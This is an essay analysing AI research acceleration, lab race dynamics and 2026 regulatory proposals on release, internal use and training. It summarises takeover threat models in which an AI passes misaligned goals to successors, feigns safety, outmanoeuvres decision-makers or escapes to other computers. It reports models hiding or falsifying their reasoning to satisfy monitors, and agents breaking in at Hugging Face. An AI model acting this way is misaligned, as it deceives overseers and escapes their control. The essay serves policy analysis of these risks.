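*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but in much of AI research it is not.

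These results are compatible with METR's. METR measured how fast people and AI progress together, and also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Research can double in speed without an automated researcher. Suppose a project used to take ten months, and AI can now do 60% of the work six times as fast. The project now takes five months, with four months of human work and one month of AI work. But it will still take at least four months until AI takes over some of the human part.

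Forecasts of rapid acceleration depend heavily on when that happens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Epoch's test suggests that the models available by October still lacked something important. But companies may have better unreleased models, and Owen and Bye stress how quickly scores are rising.

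### Human checks take up a growing share of the time

The same example shows why carelessness may become more rewarding as AI does more of the research. Suppose one of the four months of human work goes into checking results. Before AI helped, skipping the checks would have shortened the project from ten months to nine, or by 10%. Now it shortens the project from five months to four, or by 20%, because the checks still take a month while the whole project takes half as long.

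A lab that skipped the checks might lose the time it saved. Owen and Bye had to verify every claim their agents made, and a lab that simply believed such claims would build on methods that do not work. If a quarter of its projects had to start again, the delays would cancel out the month saved on each project. But this risk gives a lab a reason to catch only the errors that damage performance. A race would give it no reason to look for a hidden flaw in a model's goals, which could pass through unchecked research without slowing anyone down.

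### Why delaying only the release may come too late

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026 on an informal blog of the AI Futures Project, draws a conclusion for safety policy. Its model of how an AI might take over has four steps:

1. A company uses an AI internally to do AI research on its own, while the public has no access to it.
2. That AI builds a more capable successor.
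3. The company releases the successor. If it has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does.
4. If not, the successor becomes the company's new internal researcher, and the cycle repeats.

A test before release may come too late to prevent the catastrophe at the third step, because the successor's goals depend on the AI that built it. If that AI is misaligned, or loyal only to a few people, it is in a strong position to pass its goals on. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the same group, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030, more than two years after the last good chance to intervene.

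A delayed release also widens the gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to the public. AI may advance faster than society can understand it, while a few people hold abilities nobody else has. The public also has to wait for useful applications, such as tools that help people coordinate or do safety research. AI Futures Notes doubts that giving a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, brings most of the benefits of a public release. It tentatively advises delaying a release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

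The size of the gap depends on how fast research moves as well as how long the developer holds the model. At METR's estimated pace, the 15 weeks between internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 correspond to about 30 weeks of progress at the earlier rate. That is slightly more than the six months OpenAI held GPT-4 before release in 2022 and 2023, when AI helped much less with research.

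The argument that release tests come too late holds if AI does most of the research and people cannot tell what it has passed on to its successors. Epoch's results suggest this was not yet the case in October 2026. The advice to release sooner needs more support, because releasing a misaligned model does not stop the company from using it to build the next one. Release helps only if outsiders notice the problem and can make the company respond, whereas delaying internal use addresses the danger directly.

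### Objections and replies

**Misuse.** An early release gives dangerous abilities to criminals as well as defenders. AI Futures Notes accepts that once models can help cause a catastrophe, delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but it considers the risk from Mythos-level models quite low. It finds the effect over one to five years unclear, because earlier releases let society learn about risks by using successive models and let more defenders prepare. It also considers never releasing the most capable models, so that defenders always stay well ahead. This would be expensive and require great discipline, and society would be less prepared if public models later improved suddenly.

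That policy would also need every capable developer to follow it, and the release of Kimi K3 makes this look unlikely. Biological weapons may call for a different policy from cyberattacks. AI Futures Notes predicts that defence against biological weapons will be harder, but that developers will be able to refuse dangerous requests without depriving defenders of much.

AI Futures Notes says the biggest disadvantage of early release is plausibly that it speeds up rivals. Other developers can distil a released model or use it for their own research, which brings dangerous capabilities closer and shrinks the leader's lead. The essay guesses that the benefits of early release are still larger, and suggests blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has tried to do with Fable 5.

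The essay does not discuss two drawbacks of this suggestion. If the public version refuses to help with AI research while the company's own staff have an unrestricted one, the gap between internal and public models remains in the ability that matters most to the argument. The refusals may also hinder outside safety researchers, whose work often resembles the research that a company wants to block.

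**Internal use as a test of alignment.** A company can learn a lot about a model by letting its own staff use it first. Mythos Preview supports this objection, because its most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff began using it widely. AI Futures Notes gives the point some weight but favours trying models in settings where less is at stake than in AI research. Anthropic could have let staff use Mythos Preview for ordinary office work before giving it access to research systems.

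For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, the essay goes further and recommends public release before any internal use for research. Release tests would then delay research use as well, so a lab that skipped them would gain time in both the race to train and the race to deploy. Under the formula above, 15 weeks of tests would delay the next model by three weeks if the new model raises research speed from 1.6 to 2, and by seven and a half weeks if it raises it from 1 to 2. A company that adopted the policy alone would therefore lose considerable time to its competitors.

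**Withholding the model until it is safe.** An AI probably needs less capability to take over after release than from inside a company. A released model works in more places and deals with more people, and its users may give it control of important systems. So a company might hope to hold back an AI that could take over if released but not from inside the company.

Withholding a release offers protection for only a limited time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model needs a capability of 100 to take over after release and 130 to take over from inside the company, and that the company's best model gains 10 a month. Withholding the release once the model reaches 100 then offers three months of protection, or only six weeks if AI doubles the speed of research. To gain more time, the company has to slow down training.

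AI Futures Notes also doubts that a company could keep such an AI in-house. The AI might pretend to be safe, or outmanoeuvre the people who decide whether to release it. Competition would push the company to sell something so useful. The AI might also escape to other computers, or someone might steal and release it.

Delaying releases could get companies and governments used to delaying internal use and training too. AI Futures Notes finds this quite possible, and asks people who support release delays for this reason to say so openly.

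### Which catastrophes need a release?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reserve the word "catastrophic" for harm at least as bad as 100 million deaths. They stress that different kinds of catastrophe could happen at different stages of AI development. Their list includes takeover by a misaligned AI, world domination by whoever controls an obedient AI, preventive war, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. The table also includes misuse by outsiders and theft.

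| Danger | Does it need a release? | Likely effect of delaying only the release |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Yes, unless they steal the weights | Gives defenders time |
| Theft of the weights | No | Helps slightly |
| Concentration of power | No | Makes it worse |
| Sudden loss of control | No, but a release may make it easier | Helps for a limited time |
| Preventive war | No | Unclear |
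| Gradual loss of control | Yes | Postpones it |

The theft of a model's weights matters mainly because it can lead to the other dangers. Serving a model to millions of customers requires keeping its weights in more data centres, so delaying release may slightly reduce the opportunities for theft, though good security reduces them much more.

Delaying a release probably increases the risk of concentration of power. A group that wants to use AI to dominate others gains nothing by sharing it, and its advantage grows with the gap between its own AI and everyone else's.

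A government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI has a motive to start a preventive war, whether or not the AI is for sale. Secrecy could avoid provoking an attack by hiding the advance, but it could also lead a government to fear progress that has not happened.

Gradual loss of control is the clearest example of a danger from the race to deploy. It happens when companies, governments and individuals hand over one decision after another to AI because their competitors are doing the same, until people can no longer take them back. An AI that only one company's staff can use does not have this effect on society, though something similar could happen inside the company.

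Of these dangers, misuse and loss of control have already occurred on a small scale, while the concern about concentrated power still rests mainly on reasoning.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

By late 2026 some people at the leading companies were considering whether to stop releasing their strongest models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. Some employees think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. One proposal is to reserve future frontier models for internal use and give outsiders access through narrower products, such as ones for science or business.

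Keeping the models internal would protect the public from misuse until another developer released something similar. It would also make the gap between internal and public models permanent, while the company kept using its strongest models to build stronger ones. The sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it to satisfy monitors. If that is right, such a model is a poor choice for building its successor, even if no customer ever uses it.

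Money limits the proposal too. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion in October and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. It could not pay for that without selling something, so it would probably sell weaker or narrower models and use the proceeds to train the ones it did not release. Developers would still race to deploy, but with less capable models, and the public would see less of the race to train.

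OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but this addresses only part of the employees' concern. Anthropic's spokesperson answered the proposal more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. Because pretraining is the first stage of a model's development, the delay held back internal use as well as any release.

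## Laws and proposals that act at release, at internal use or at training

Anthropic chose to delay its pretraining, and it could choose differently if a rival caught up. A law can bind developers that would never choose to wait. But a law that delays everyone equally leaves the gap between careful and careless developers unchanged. It reduces the advantage of carelessness only if it makes careless developers spend time that careful ones spend anyway.

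The table sorts the main rules of late 2026 by when they apply. The entries on the state and EU rules follow *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which examines how each rule treats models that a company uses only internally.

| When it applies | Rule | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | New York's RAISE Act | Large developers register with the state |
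| Throughout a model's life | EU code of practice | Signatories assess and reduce serious risks |
| Internal use | California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers assess risks and send the state confidential summaries every quarter |
| Internal use | EU AI Act | Its duties probably apply once a company puts a model to work |
| Before release | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers publish a transparency report |
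| Before release | EU code of practice | Signatories write a detailed report on the model |
| Before release | US executive order of June 2026 | Developers may give the government access up to 30 days early |
| After release | US export-control order of 12 June 2026 | Anthropic had to deny foreign nationals two models |
| No fixed moment | White House Accord of September 2026 | Signatories adopt controls, monitoring, audits and board oversight |

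### Rules that apply at release

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, and defines deploying as making the model available to a third party. The RAISE Act, which became law three months later, has nearly identical provisions. The duty doesn't include testing for a set time, so a careless developer can comply quickly. If the duty had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would have delayed Google by at most the three weeks Google took to publish the model card. In the two-lab example, spending three weeks on such a report would lower the careless lab's probability of releasing first from 0.91 to 0.86.

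The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for government access before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). If both labs gave the government 30 days of access, and the careful lab fitted this into its existing testing period, the careless lab's chance of releasing first would fall to 0.84. But because the framework is voluntary, the careless lab can decline. If only the careful lab took part, and the access added a month to its schedule, the careless lab's chance would rise to 0.95.

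The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was compulsory, but it came after the models were released and applied to only one company. A rival whose model nobody had checked for flaws would have gained from the 19 days that Fable 5 was off the market. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Such a system gives companies little reason to be careful and some reason to avoid scrutiny, unless officials apply the same standard to every developer.

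A compulsory review could do much more. If a law made every lab complete the 3.5 months of tests and filters that the careless lab skips, that lab would keep only the half month it saves in training. Its chance of releasing first would fall from 0.91 to 0.57, while its chance of training first would stay at 0.57. With the longer delay from careful training in 2026, the law would cut its chance of releasing first from 0.96 to 0.73 and leave its chance of training first at 0.73.

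This works only if the review counts tests the careful lab has already done. If officials instead added 3.5 months of their own tests to whatever each lab did, the careless lab would keep its whole advantage.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to such a review. It would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and weights, and would bar developers that did not comply from deploying their systems. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so, as Kwon and Casper point out, a company could break the disclosure rules and still use a very capable model internally for years without triggering the ban.

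### What the same laws require for internal use

SB 53 and the RAISE Act address unreleased models. A large developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review these assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company can argue that a model running across its research teams is still under development.

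The laws also let companies decide which changes to a model are large enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change seemed important enough to report. The next quarterly summary can arrive up to three months after staff begin using a model, but Anthropic publicly announced Mythos Preview only six weeks after first using it internally.

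The EU's AI Act may cover internal use, because its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for a company's "own use". The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. They acknowledge that the boundaries are untested.

The accompanying code of practice comes closest to regulating training. It requires signatories to assess and reduce serious risks along the "entire model lifecycle", and to evaluate a model again when its training compute or access to tools crosses a threshold. But signatories define their own levels of acceptable risk, and they have to give regulators the detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description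 of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

None of these duties sets a minimum delay before internal use. A developer could base its assessment on a one-day test like Anthropic's, or on a worse one. The rules therefore do little to reduce a careless developer's advantage in the race to train, though they may expose some dangers earlier. In the race to deploy, they add little to what the release rules already require.

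### An accord that sets no speed limit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of a model's life but is voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

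Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan notes that the Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

Auditors could still narrow the gap between careful and careless developers by making the careless ones add missing safeguards. For example, an auditor who insisted on full monitoring of RL runs would remove most of the time a lab saves by training carelessly. The effect depends on how strict the auditors are. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, regards the question of who checks the auditors as a giant loophole. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the concern is sound because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

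### A wait before a model helps to build its successor

The most specific proposal for acting before release came from Anthropic's chief executive on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause but proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the frontier.

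Under the speed limit, a developer that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Anthropic's staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during those days.

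The earlier formula for a head start in internal use gives how much a developer loses by waiting when an equally able rival does not. In the next table, the lower figures are for a new model that raises research speed from 1.6 to 2 times the unaided speed, and the higher figures are for one that raises it from 1 to 2 times.

| Length of wait | Delay to the next model | Rival's chance of training that model first |
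|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3–7 days | 51–53% |
| 60 days | 12–30 days | 55–63% |
| 90 days | 18–45 days | 58–69% |

If the law made both labs wait, each would be back at 50%. A compulsory waiting period therefore removes the advantage a careless lab gains by using a new model immediately. It doesn't affect the time a lab saves by careless training, or the race to release a model that already exists.

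The table also suggests why Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait than it recommends for everyone. Its other voluntary step set it back more in the race. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. By the same method, a six-week delay gives an equally able rival a 68% chance of training its next model first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

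Critics consider the waiting period far too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's latest model of rapid AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Each delay is more than twice as long as the wait itself because the wait recurs with every new AI model, but it is still modest because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing would gain a year or two.

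Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström now thinks the proposals amount to slowing to 85 km/h, when the driver needs to stop.

A legal waiting period would also need to define precisely which models it covers and when it starts. A developer could avoid it by training a series of models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview while the company was still improving it, so a wait that began only when training ended might come too late.

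Another objection is that an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A six-month lead would last for four models if each 90-day wait set American developers back 45 days, or for ten if it set them back 18. The lead could disappear sooner if the delays compound, or last longer if export controls on chips also slow Chinese developers, as Amodei wants.

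### Power to stop a training run

Two other parts of Amodei's plan apply earlier still. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine it for biological, cyber, national-security and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train.

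The effect on the race to train depends on the test an agency applies. Amodei considered a limit on compute for capability research but now prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security. A compute limit slows careful and careless labs alike. If the limit also counts compute used for monitoring, the careful lab can do less research than its rival.

A rule that requires safeguards at a capability threshold could reverse the careless lab's advantage. Suppose the careless lab reaches the threshold half a month before the careful lab on average, but then needs two months to build safeguards that the careful lab already has. That puts it a month and a half behind on average, and its chance of passing the threshold first falls from 0.57 without the rule to 0.31. The two months are an assumption, but the advantage reverses whenever building safeguards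 late takes longer than the time saved by postponing them.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, makes a similar proposal. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. Each limit would rise only after developers had shown that their safeguards were adequate. If everyone complied, the first developer to reach a limit would gain nothing by getting there without safeguards.

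Parekh notes that OpenAI's plan includes no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. A developer that ignored the agreed limit could keep training while the others prepared their safeguards. If that preparation took two months, the developer would gain two months on them. Without enforcement, an agreed limit therefore gives a careless developer its biggest advantage when the models are most dangerous.

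TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reported that an earlier draft bill by Anthropic, which Politico obtained, would permit a block only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This threshold is far below the scale of catastrophe, which is sensible for a rule meant to prevent one. An agency would still have to forecast the harm before the developer had finished the model.

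### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the companies they are meant to control. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Amodei of this over his November plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Critics with very different politics share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

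Part of Amodei's reply is in the details of the plan. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small start-ups would be exempt. States could exceed the minimum set by federal law, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

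The charge of regulatory capture is weakest against the waiting period, which would make a leader stop using a new model for capability research while a follower without such a model could carry on as before. The charge is more plausible against a licence to train, because a rich company can meet an expensive standard more easily than an equally careful but poorer rival, and a company that helps to write the standard can choose one it already meets. A requirement for safeguards that users cannot remove would favour closed models over open-weight ones. There is a safety reason for that requirement, but it would also protect Anthropic's sales. Lawmakers could reduce the danger of capture by having an independent agency write the tests.

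*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks had proposed product liability in September as an alternative to government approval. The EU's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability makes careless releases more expensive without delaying careful ones, so it can reduce the careless developer's advantage in the race to deploy. It has much less effect on the race to train unless an unreleased model harms someone outside the company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. It is also a poor deterrent to catastrophe, since no company could pay for the damage and the courts might no longer function. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but not sufficient.

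Political support is uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats, who have called for stronger AI laws, take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Why rules on training are harder to enforce

A release is public, while a training run or a new internal model can stay secret. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to establish that a law covers a model, but often cannot demand it until they have established that the law applies. New York's register, which developers must renew every two years, identifies the companies to watch but not the models they have.

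The penalty needed to deter a violation depends on how likely the lab is to be caught. A lab that skips 3.5 months of compulsory release tests will almost certainly be caught, so ordering it to withdraw the model for 3.5 months cancels the gain. A lab that saves 1.8 months by training carelessly may never be caught. If the penalty is a six-month halt to training, inspectors have to catch at least 30% of these violations before cheating stops saving time on average. If the halt is two months, they have to catch at least 90%.

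Inspection could raise the chance of detection. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit their plans for clinical trials before the trials begin. The evaluators in Amodei's proposal would have a similar role, with access like an employee's. Companies could also keep records of every significant change to a model and give regulators their test results instead of summaries. Duties that begin once a model has used a set amount of computing power would be hard to evade, because they would apply whatever the company calls the work. But such a threshold could miss a dangerous model that runs only briefly.

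Reporting rules help mainly after something has gone wrong. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. OpenAI discovered its break-in at Hugging Face on 19 July. If the incident qualified and the clock started then, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 3 August and a 72-hour deadline on 22 July. Neither rule would clearly have required OpenAI to report the notes its agents left on a server in May, when a warning would have been most useful.

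SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but an engineer who notices something strange during a training run may not qualify. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. Extending SB 53's protection to everyone who works on training would not delay developers, so it would not put careful ones at a disadvantage.

Kwon and Casper also suggest barring a company from releasing models until it has shown that its internal use complies with the law. Release is visible, so regulators could use it to enforce rules on internal use that they cannot see. A company that needs revenue to pay for chips could not ignore the threat for long. But the penalty would do little to deter a company that could afford to keep its strongest model to itself.
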